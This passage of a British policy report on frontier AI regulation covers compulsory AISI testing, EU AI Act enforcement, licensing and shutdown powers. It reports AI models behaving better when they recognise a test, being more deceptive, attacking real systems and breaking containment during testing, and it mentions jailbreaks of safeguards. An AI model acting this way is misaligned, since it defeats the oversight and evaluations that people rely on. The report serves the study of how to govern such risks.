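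The duty should also apply to the underlying model instead of the product. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so a duty triggered by sale in Britain would have missed it, even though Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, was on general release. Models in internal use need a different trigger, because they may never go on sale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review the company carries out before deploying a model internally, and an outside test could take place then.

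A minimum testing period would stop developers from squeezing the tests into the last few days before release. The American figure of 30 days is a reasonable starting point, and the period should begin only once AISI has everything it is entitled to. Thirty days is a long time for a company that releases a major model every month or two, but AISI could avoid much of the delay by testing while the developer runs its own final tests. Urgent security fixes should be exempt from the waiting period.

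The developer should then have to respond in writing to each serious finding, saying whether it has fixed the problem, disputes the result or accepts the risk, and why. This would add very little work for a careful company. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but if something later went wrong, ministers and courts could see what the company knew.

Parliament would also have to decide who controls redactions. On 30 November, Liam Byrne complained to the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe, according to his transcript (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Redaction can be justified, since a detailed account of a weakness helps attackers, but a company should not be the only judge of which parts of an outsider's criticism the public may read. A regulator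 that held the full text could decide instead.

AISI cannot test everything, so private firms would probably have to do some of the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical national infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. Parliament could extend the idea to compulsory tests of frontier models. Britain already has firms in this field, such as Apollo Research and Faculty AI, and the government has set up an £11 million fund to develop assurance technology. AISI is currently a research body, so ministers would have to widen its remit.

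A tester paid by the developer may be lenient because it wants to be hired again. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the tester itself, charging the developer a fee and having AISI repeat a sample of the work. Alternatively, independent experts might work inside the labs, as Burnham has suggested. They would see far more than a visitor does, including models in internal use, but after a year they might start to think like the labs' own staff. Rotating them regularly would help.

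Finally, models need to be tested again after significant changes. New training is the clearest reason to retest, but a developer can also change what users can do with a model by giving it new tools or relaxing a filter. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5.1, for example, let any user search source code for vulnerabilities. If a company started allowing this on a model already on sale, the risk would change even though the weights were the same ones AISI had tested. The Act could require a fresh test after any change that might materially increase a dangerous capability or weaken a safeguard, with a code of practice giving examples to reduce disputes between developers and AISI over which updates qualify.

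### Would compulsion make the tests worse?

If developers had a legal duty to let AISI test their models, it would no longer have to negotiate access to each one. It could also press developers harder, because a body that relies on them to invite it back has a reason to be tactful about its findings, even if its staff never consciously soften them.

The case against legislation is that some of the most valuable help developers give testers is hard to require by law. A developer's engineers can tell testers which prompts bring out a model's abilities, or mention an odd result they can't explain. If a bad finding can lead to enforcement, the company's lawyers may want to approve every answer. AISI would then get only the items listed in the statute, on the last permitted day. Ministers also fear that a law would end Britain's early access to models altogether.

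The worry that a law would weaken cooperation is reasonable, but there is little evidence either way. Labour evidently thought the two were compatible when it made its original plan, since SCL describes the proposed statutory footing as a way to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. In September 2026, with no law in place, AISI got less than minimal cooperation on Mythos 5.1.

Parliament could limit the damage by keeping the testers separate from the enforcers. AISI would run the tests and could keep ordinary findings confidential, telling a regulator only about serious dangers and refusals to cooperate. Developers could still volunteer more than the Act required, and those that wanted useful feedback would have a reason to. This would not protect AISI from another request like the one in September, which under the Act would have made a developer choose between its legal duty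 in Britain and the wishes of its own government.

### What a test can show

Testing can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. One successful attack shows that the model can carry it out, but a clean record leaves room for failures that the test missed. Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. A model that complied with 1% of such requests would still pass this test about one time in twenty, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The testers can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but a rate just under that would still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million requests. This estimate also assumes that the 300 requests resemble what users will send, whereas attackers look for requests that nobody tested.

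Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyber attack in 2% of attempts, each independent of the others. A tester who tries once will almost certainly record a failure. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, so a criminal who makes 100 attempts will probably succeed. Better tools and more working time also raise the chance of success. A report of no dangerous capability means little unless it also gives the number of attempts, the tools used and the hours spent.

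Developers are fairly open about how much their assessments rely on judgement. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model acting against the company's intentions, from "very low" to "low", after incidents came to light in cybersecurity evaluations.

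Models that recognise tests are harder to evaluate. If a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested, the result is a poor guide to what it will do for customers. OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. Anthropic lists two related limitations in its August risk report: such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and its models may be better at acting undetected than it believes.

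Even good test results can be disputed. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two organisations disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or were better at recognising a test.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but this can be dangerous. In a July 2026 test with a live internet connection, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Testers can also read the model's recorded reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, examine its internal workings, or compare its test behaviour with logs of ordinary use. All of these methods need much deeper access than a customer has, which is a strong reason to write that access into any legal duty. The methods may still not be enough.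 The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's warning to the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

Parliament should therefore be careful about what a completed test entitles a developer to. If passing became a legal defence, companies would train their models to pass, and AISI would share the blame for dangers it had no realistic chance of finding. The developer should remain responsible for the model after AISI has tested it.

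## The European Union's binding duties for powerful models

The EU AI Act also leaves the developer responsible for its model. A frontier model does not need official approval before release, but its developer must assess and reduce its dangers and answer to a regulator that can demand evidence and impose large fines. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026, which makes the Act the most complete working example of frontier regulation by statute.

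Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents. The American state laws do not cover manipulation or fundamental rights. CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any of those laws.

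### One developer's path through the Act

Suppose a Californian company plans to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sell access to it in France and Germany. This amount of computation is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the company must notify the Commission that the model poses systemic risk, perhaps months before training ends. It must also appoint a representative in the EU to deal with the AI Office.

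Article 55 then sets out the company's main duties in a few lines. The company must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The article does not specify details such as how many tests to run.

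The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that follows that chapter goes through these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
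2. It identifies the model's risks. It always has to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and it must look for others.
3. It analyses each risk with tests and other evidence, normally including tests by qualified outside evaluators.
4. It compares the results with "risk tiers", the levels of dangerous capability that it defined in its framework, and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
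5. It protects the weights from theft, at least by criminals outside the company and by its own staff.
6. It sends the AI Office a model report with the test results and its reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

After release, the company also has to monitor how people use the model and, for its most capable models, update the report at least every six months.

This is much more demanding than California's law, which lets a developer comply by describing whatever it already does. The Code still lets companies define their own risk tiers, so it only partly addresses the Byrne committee's complaint about self-set thresholds, but EU officials see the full reasoning and can challenge it.

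Timing is a bigger weakness, because the model report is not due until the day of release. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore be reading the report when millions of people are already using the model. The Code also excuses a company from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

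In the EU, the public sees less than officials do, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, companies publish their frameworks, but officials have little to examine in private. A British law could easily require both published frameworks and private disclosure to officials.

### What signing the Code gives a company

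Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind companies either way. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, while a company that refuses to sign must prove its compliance by other means. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust and tell other companies to expect more requests for information. The Act also directs the Commission to consider commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine.

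Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign, objecting in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

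Meta's objection to the Code's reach had some merit. The Act does not require outside evaluation, as CSIS observes, whereas the Code makes it the normal practice. Meta can still show that it meets Article 55 in some other way, which is a reasonable arrangement for a company that thinks the experts chose the wrong method.

Signing gives no immunity. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and they are the first two companies to face an investigation.

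### Powers and fines

The AI Office's powers increase in steps. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

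If a developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can also settle the case by making them legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often change their behaviour to end an investigation. A settlement could get a safeguard repaired much sooner than a court battle would, but officials eager for a quick result might accept commitments that are too weak.

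Fines give the other powers their force. The Commission can fine a developer that deliberately or negligently breaches its duties, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €30 billion in turnover:

0.03 × €30 billion = €900 million

California's cap is $1 million per violation, so the European maximum is nearly 1,000 times as high. For this company, €900 million is about eleven days' turnover, while the maximum Californian fine for one violation is roughly 15 minutes' turnover. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A start-up with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined 30% of it.

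These are maximum fines, and the Commission must keep each fine proportionate to the breach. A high maximum won't deter companies that think the regulator will never use it. The Commission opened cases against X and other platforms soon after the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, began to apply to them in 2023. Christoph points out that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

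### What the AI Office has done so far

Before August 2026 the Commission had to ask for access to models, much as AISI does. OpenAI offered it access to a new model that spring. Anthropic was slower with Mythos, and declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the EU would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began. Anthropic agreed to provide access in June, after months of discussion (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The approaching August deadline may have influenced its decision.

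The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

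The incidents of that summer were a harder test. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that officials asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

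This is the clearest evidence so far of what a statute adds. AISI has more technical specialists than the AI Office's safety team, but it could only ask again if a company gave it an inadequate account of an incident.

By early December the Commission had not fined a model developer or ordered anyone to withdraw a model. Its spokesman had raised that possibility on 11 September, telling developers to "get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the first formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The AI Office has spent four months asking questions, which shows that it is willing to use its mildest power but gives little evidence of whether it can make a developer change a dangerous practice.

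### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed a large part of the AI Act but not its frontier rules, although people sometimes think it did. The delay concerns "high-risk" systems, a category based on how an organisation uses AI, for example to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The frontier rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which is a property of the model itself, however it is used.

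| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The AI Office's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

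The Omnibus did not change the compute threshold, Article 55 or the maximum fine for model developers. Under an older transition period that still applies, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* explains. The transition period matters less every month for frontier models because companies replace them so quickly.

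The amendment extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and to systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and many countries were late in setting up those authorities. Only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Those delays weaken the rules on recruitment software far more than the rules on frontier models, which the Commission enforces directly.

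### Criticisms and replies

The most serious legal doubt is whether the Act covers the incidents that the AI Office is investigating. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's models were unreleased when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The exemption could apply because the models were being tested, or it could fail because a model attacking a real company over the internet is no longer within a test, whatever its developer intended.

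The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He is right that companies need to know the answer before they design their tests. If the Commission loses on this point in court, the EU will have detailed rules for released models but very few for internal use, which is when these models caused damage.

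Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, made the related criticism that the AI Office cannot restrict a model's access to the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Article 93 does provide for restriction, withdrawal and recall. But the office acts by requiring the developer to take these steps, and the penalty for ignoring it is a fine, so in practice Scannell's description is more accurate than the Commission's talk of recalls suggests.

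Other critics find the duties too vague. Words such as "adequate" and "state of the art" let a regulator demand more each year and let a company claim that it has done enough. More exact words would quickly become outdated, though. The Code also gives any company that wants certainty a detailed way to comply, which makes the objection much weaker than it would be against a law without such a code.

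The AI Office is also thinly staffed. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 people in July 2026, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission proposed adding 38 more, but this depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

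Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This is sensible because a dozen companies need far fewer inspectors than a million shops do. The 60 experts on the scientific panel can also help, but 38 safety staff will still struggle to check several long model reports a month, investigate two escapes and prepare for litigation against companies with vast legal budgets.

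The US government is also putting pressure on the EU. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". A regulator that depends on political support may hesitate to impose a similar fine on OpenAI.

Companies also complain about uncertainty, and some warn that it will keep new models out of Europe. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI found no strong evidence that the AI Act has done so, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026), but they studied a period before enforcement began.

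### What Britain could copy

The most useful feature to copy is the division between a short statutory duty and a detailed code, with companies free to meet the duty in other ways. Parliament could properly debate a clause as short as Article 55, and experts could update the code as testing methods improve. The power to demand information, and to penalise companies that refuse or give misleading answers, is just as important. Fines based on turnover already exist in Britain, where Ofcom can fine online platforms up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

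A British bill should also avoid two faults in the EU rules. It should require developers to submit the model report well before release, so that AISI can read it during the testing period and check the claims that look weakest. It should state that the duties cover testing and internal use by frontier developers, but exempt academic research that poses no comparable danger. British drafters can learn from what happened to Hugging Face.

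Some of the EU's strength comes from the size of its single market, which has about 450 million people, more than six times as many as the United Kingdom. A developer would lose far less by leaving Britain or being ordered to withdraw a model there. Parliament can match the EU's fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, but that might exceed what a developer earns in Britain in a year, and one with few British assets might leave instead of paying.

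A duty to share documents depends much less on market size. Companies that follow the Code already write frameworks and model reports for the Commission, and sending copies to AISI would take almost no extra work. The Commission has to keep the confidential versions to itself, so AISI would need its own right to receive them from the companies.

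## Licensing and the power to stop a model

Licensing makes it illegal to train or release a model until a public authority approves it. A developer subject only to a power to stop may go ahead unless the authority objects. In Europe, for example, developers need no permission to release a model, but officials can order them to withdraw it if it is dangerous. People confuse licensing with a power to stop partly because every licensing system also lets the authority stop a model by revoking its licence.

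The difference matters most when the authority is slow. If it takes four months to work out whether a model is dangerous, licensing keeps a harmless model off the market for that time, while a power to stop leaves a dangerous one on sale.

A compulsory waiting period is a compromise in which the developer notifies the authority, waits a fixed time and may then proceed unless the authority objects. Britain already does something similar for takeovers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers of companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, must notify the government, which has 30 working days to clear the deal or open a fuller investigation.

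| Mechanism | The developer's starting position | If the authority is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | May not proceed without approval | The model waits |
| Notice and waiting period | May proceed once the period ends | The model goes ahead |
| Power to stop | May proceed at once | The model stays in use |

### How a licence would work

A licensing law first has to specify which event needs permission. This could be the start of a large training run, the first use of a model inside the company that developed it, its release to customers or the publication of its weights. One licence could cover all of these, with a separate approval at each stage.

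The developer then files its evidence. Companies in other dangerous industries often present such evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For a frontier model, the case would set out what the model can do, which safeguards prevent harm and how the developer tested them. Officials would look for the weakest step in the argument and ask for more evidence on it.

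A licensing authority also needs a standard for judging models, which is the hardest part of the law to write. If it demanded proof of safety, it would have to refuse every advanced model, because no developer can yet prove that its model is safe. It could instead ask whether a model would add much to the danger from models already available. That is easier to assess, but each approval raises the baseline for the next, so many small increases in danger could add up to a large one that the authority never approved as a whole.

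The deadlines the authority can meet depend on its staffing. If developers submit six models a month between them and each review takes two months, the authority will have twelve reviews open at any time. Even if all of AISI's hundred or so specialists worked on them, there would be only about eight people for each model. The Act also has to specify what happens when a deadline passes without a decision. Approval by default would let models through without a completed review when the authority is overworked, while refusal by default would block models because the authority is short of staff.

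The authority can attach conditions to an approval, such as allowing only vetted users, forbidding certain tools or requiring the developer to monitor for misuse. A licence for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, should not automatically permit the sale of Mythos 5.1, a less restricted version of the same model.

After approval, the developer would have to return to the authority before making a change that could make the model more dangerous. The authority could revoke the licence if the developer broke a condition or new evidence undermined the safety case. Revocation needs a timetable because hospitals and businesses may depend on the model by then.

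### How licensing gained and lost support

The idea had serious support in 2023. That July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, including staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that frontier models pose three problems for regulators: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people are using it, and models can spread quickly.

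"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. The strongest enforcement option was licensing, for deployment and perhaps also for development. A lighter option was to let a supervisory authority punish breaches. Much of the rest of the plan has since become law somewhere, but Western governments have not adopted licensing.

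At a US Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. In September the senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, but Congress did not enact it.

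Critics suspected the companies' motives. A developer that already has a leading model can gain from a rule that slows everyone trying to catch up, and a large company can afford lawyers that a start-up cannot. That is a good reason to design a licence carefully and to exempt small developers, but it has little bearing on whether the danger justifies requiring a licence. OpenAI later changed its position, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

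Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a narrower approach in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, but the model would not have to pass. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

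### China's approval before launch

China has the nearest thing to a working licence. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing before a company offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing is not officially a licence, but a company cannot properly launch such a service without it.

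The company sends its documents to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the documents and may test the model before the national office completes the filing. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials put batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee at one AI company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons not very clear to them, and that the process took months.

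A technical standard from February 2024 shows what the company has to check. It lists 31 risks and sets pass marks:

- In a manual check of at least 4,000 items of training data, at least 96% must be acceptable.
- In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer.

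A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. The first listed risk is content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. The tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

More than 300 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and Chinese developers have continued to produce strong models. This is reasonable evidence that a state can review models before launch without ending its AI industry. Officials were mainly looking for other things, though, so the reviews provide almost no evidence that they can recognise a catastrophic capability. The Measures also exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public in mainland China, so a developer can train any model without this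 approval.

### Medicines and nuclear reactors

Supporters of licensing often point to medicines. In Britain a company needs permission from the medicines regulator to start a clinical trial and again to sell the drug. Permission before the trial is the more useful precedent for AI, because it is meant to protect people from harm caused by the testing itself.

A drug, though, has a fixed composition and a stated use, so doctors can give it to one group of patients, give another group a placebo and compare the outcomes. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may change it every few weeks. Some users will also spend days trying to get round a model's safeguards, a problem that drug trials don't have. A trial on ordinary users would show little about what those people could achieve.

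Nuclear licensing fits better in some ways. The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to a British site licence. These let the regulator hold up construction, commissioning and later modifications until it is satisfied, and one lets it direct the operator to shut down a plant. The operator remains responsible for safety. Parliament could likewise put staged approvals and a shutdown power in one licence for frontier models.

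The comparison with nuclear reactors fails because AI models are less well understood and harder to confine to one place. Engineers understand why a reactor overheats and have decades of operating records, while AI researchers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. A reactor also stays where an inspector can visit it, whereas someone can carry a copy of a model out of a building on a storage device. A model on a server in Virginia can serve customers in Leeds or attack a computer there.

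### The order that took Fable offline

The best evidence on the power to stop a model comes from the United States, where the government forced a frontier model off the market in June 2026 without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

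This was formally a licence requirement, but it took effect immediately for models already on sale, so in practice it was an order to stop. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the requirement did not cover.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the technical case for the directive. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them too. The US government and AISI had helped test the safeguards before launch, and no tester had found a broad way around them. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this argument, but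 AISI has found a jailbreak in every system it tested, so a law that treated any jailbreak as grounds for a recall would probably stop nearly all releases.

Officials relaxed the order in stages. In a second letter on 26 June, they allowed certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to receive Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* quotes the letter, which exempted entities named in an annex. Anthropic described the first recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and that Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

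The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied the order to foreigners from all countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or source code. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

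This episode shows that a government can stop a closed model within hours if the developer is within its reach. But without a proper statute, the government acted through a letter that was confidential until Bloomberg published it, gave no details of the security concern and rested on law written for a different problem. Anthropic itself said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

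### Proposals for a power to stop

Several American proposals would put such a power into law. A House bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July would require developers of the most powerful models to build a "kill switch". It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, which CSIS counts among the bill's most controversial provisions. Requiring that capability does not determine who can order a company to use it.

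The House bill would fine a developer up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to Roll Call. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep running the model. An order would reliably stop the largest companies only if a court backed it or the individuals who ignored it faced penalties.

In September, US Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should test the models.

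New York's original RAISE Act would have involved a court earlier. The attorney general could have enforced its ban on unreasonably risky models by asking a judge for an injunction forbidding the release. The developer would have had a hearing before losing the right to release its model, but the state would have had to prove a disputed technical claim quickly to a judge with no special knowledge of AI. The attorney general lost this option when amendments removed the ban.

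In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, quotes him calling these powers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system that threatened critical infrastructure. Shutting down a data centre would stop a model running there, but it could also cut off hospitals and banks that use it, so it makes sense only as a last resort.

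The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a power to restrict or halt deployment in ordinary regulation as well as in emergencies. It treats internal use and irreversible releases as separate gaps. This is sensible, because an order to stop selling a model does not affect copies inside the company or on other people's computers.

A British Act could avoid most of the faults of the Fable order. It should list the grounds for stopping a model and require written reasons, with a confidential annex for details that would help attackers. The authority should start with the narrowest order that would work, such as disabling one tool or limiting a model to vetted users. Developers should have to build controls in advance that let them suspend one feature, or access in one country, without cutting off every user. Each order should expire after a few weeks unless the authority renews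 it on fresh evidence, and a specialist tribunal should hear appeals within days.

### What a British order could reach

Jonathan Reynolds's objection to acting alone, reported by Business Quarter, is partly persuasive when applied to the power to stop a model, because most frontier developers are abroad. But a large American developer would probably obey an order to suspend sales in Britain, because it has customers, contracts and often staff here. It could also avoid the problem Anthropic had in June, since a customer's country is easier to check than a user's nationality.

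If the developer refused, the authority could act through the companies it relies on. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and other services to stop dealing with a website, or internet providers to block it. Parliament could extend this approach to AI services and to cloud companies with British data centres. Determined users would get round a block with a virtual private network, which hides their location, but most businesses would not build a product on a model they could not lawfully buy.

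An order against British sales would not stop the model operating abroad, so an agent running in California could still break into a British hospital's network. The order might even make things worse, because the hospital's security staff would lose a tool that foreign attackers still had. Any order on a model with strong cyber skills should therefore be able to exempt defenders, as the American letter of 26 June did.

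An open-weight model is even harder to stop. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but the weights remained free to download, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. The commentary proposes placing duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These platforms could stop most casual downloads by removing a model, but people could still share copies through mirror sites and file-sharing networks, and anyone who already had the model would keep it.

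The case for a licence is strongest for model weights, because the only effective check comes before they are published. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers, where it can still withdraw access, and apply to publish the weights some months later. Testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, so they would retrain the model to do harmful work and measure what it could then do. The authority could compare the results with those of open models already available, to avoid blocking a release that adds no new danger.

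A British licence would have little effect on a Chinese company that publishes model weights from Hangzhou and sells nothing in the United Kingdom. It would bind Google DeepMind in London and foreign developers with substantial British business. Licensing these companies might only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but defenders can use a delay of several months to repair software.

### Why release may be the wrong checkpoint

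OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

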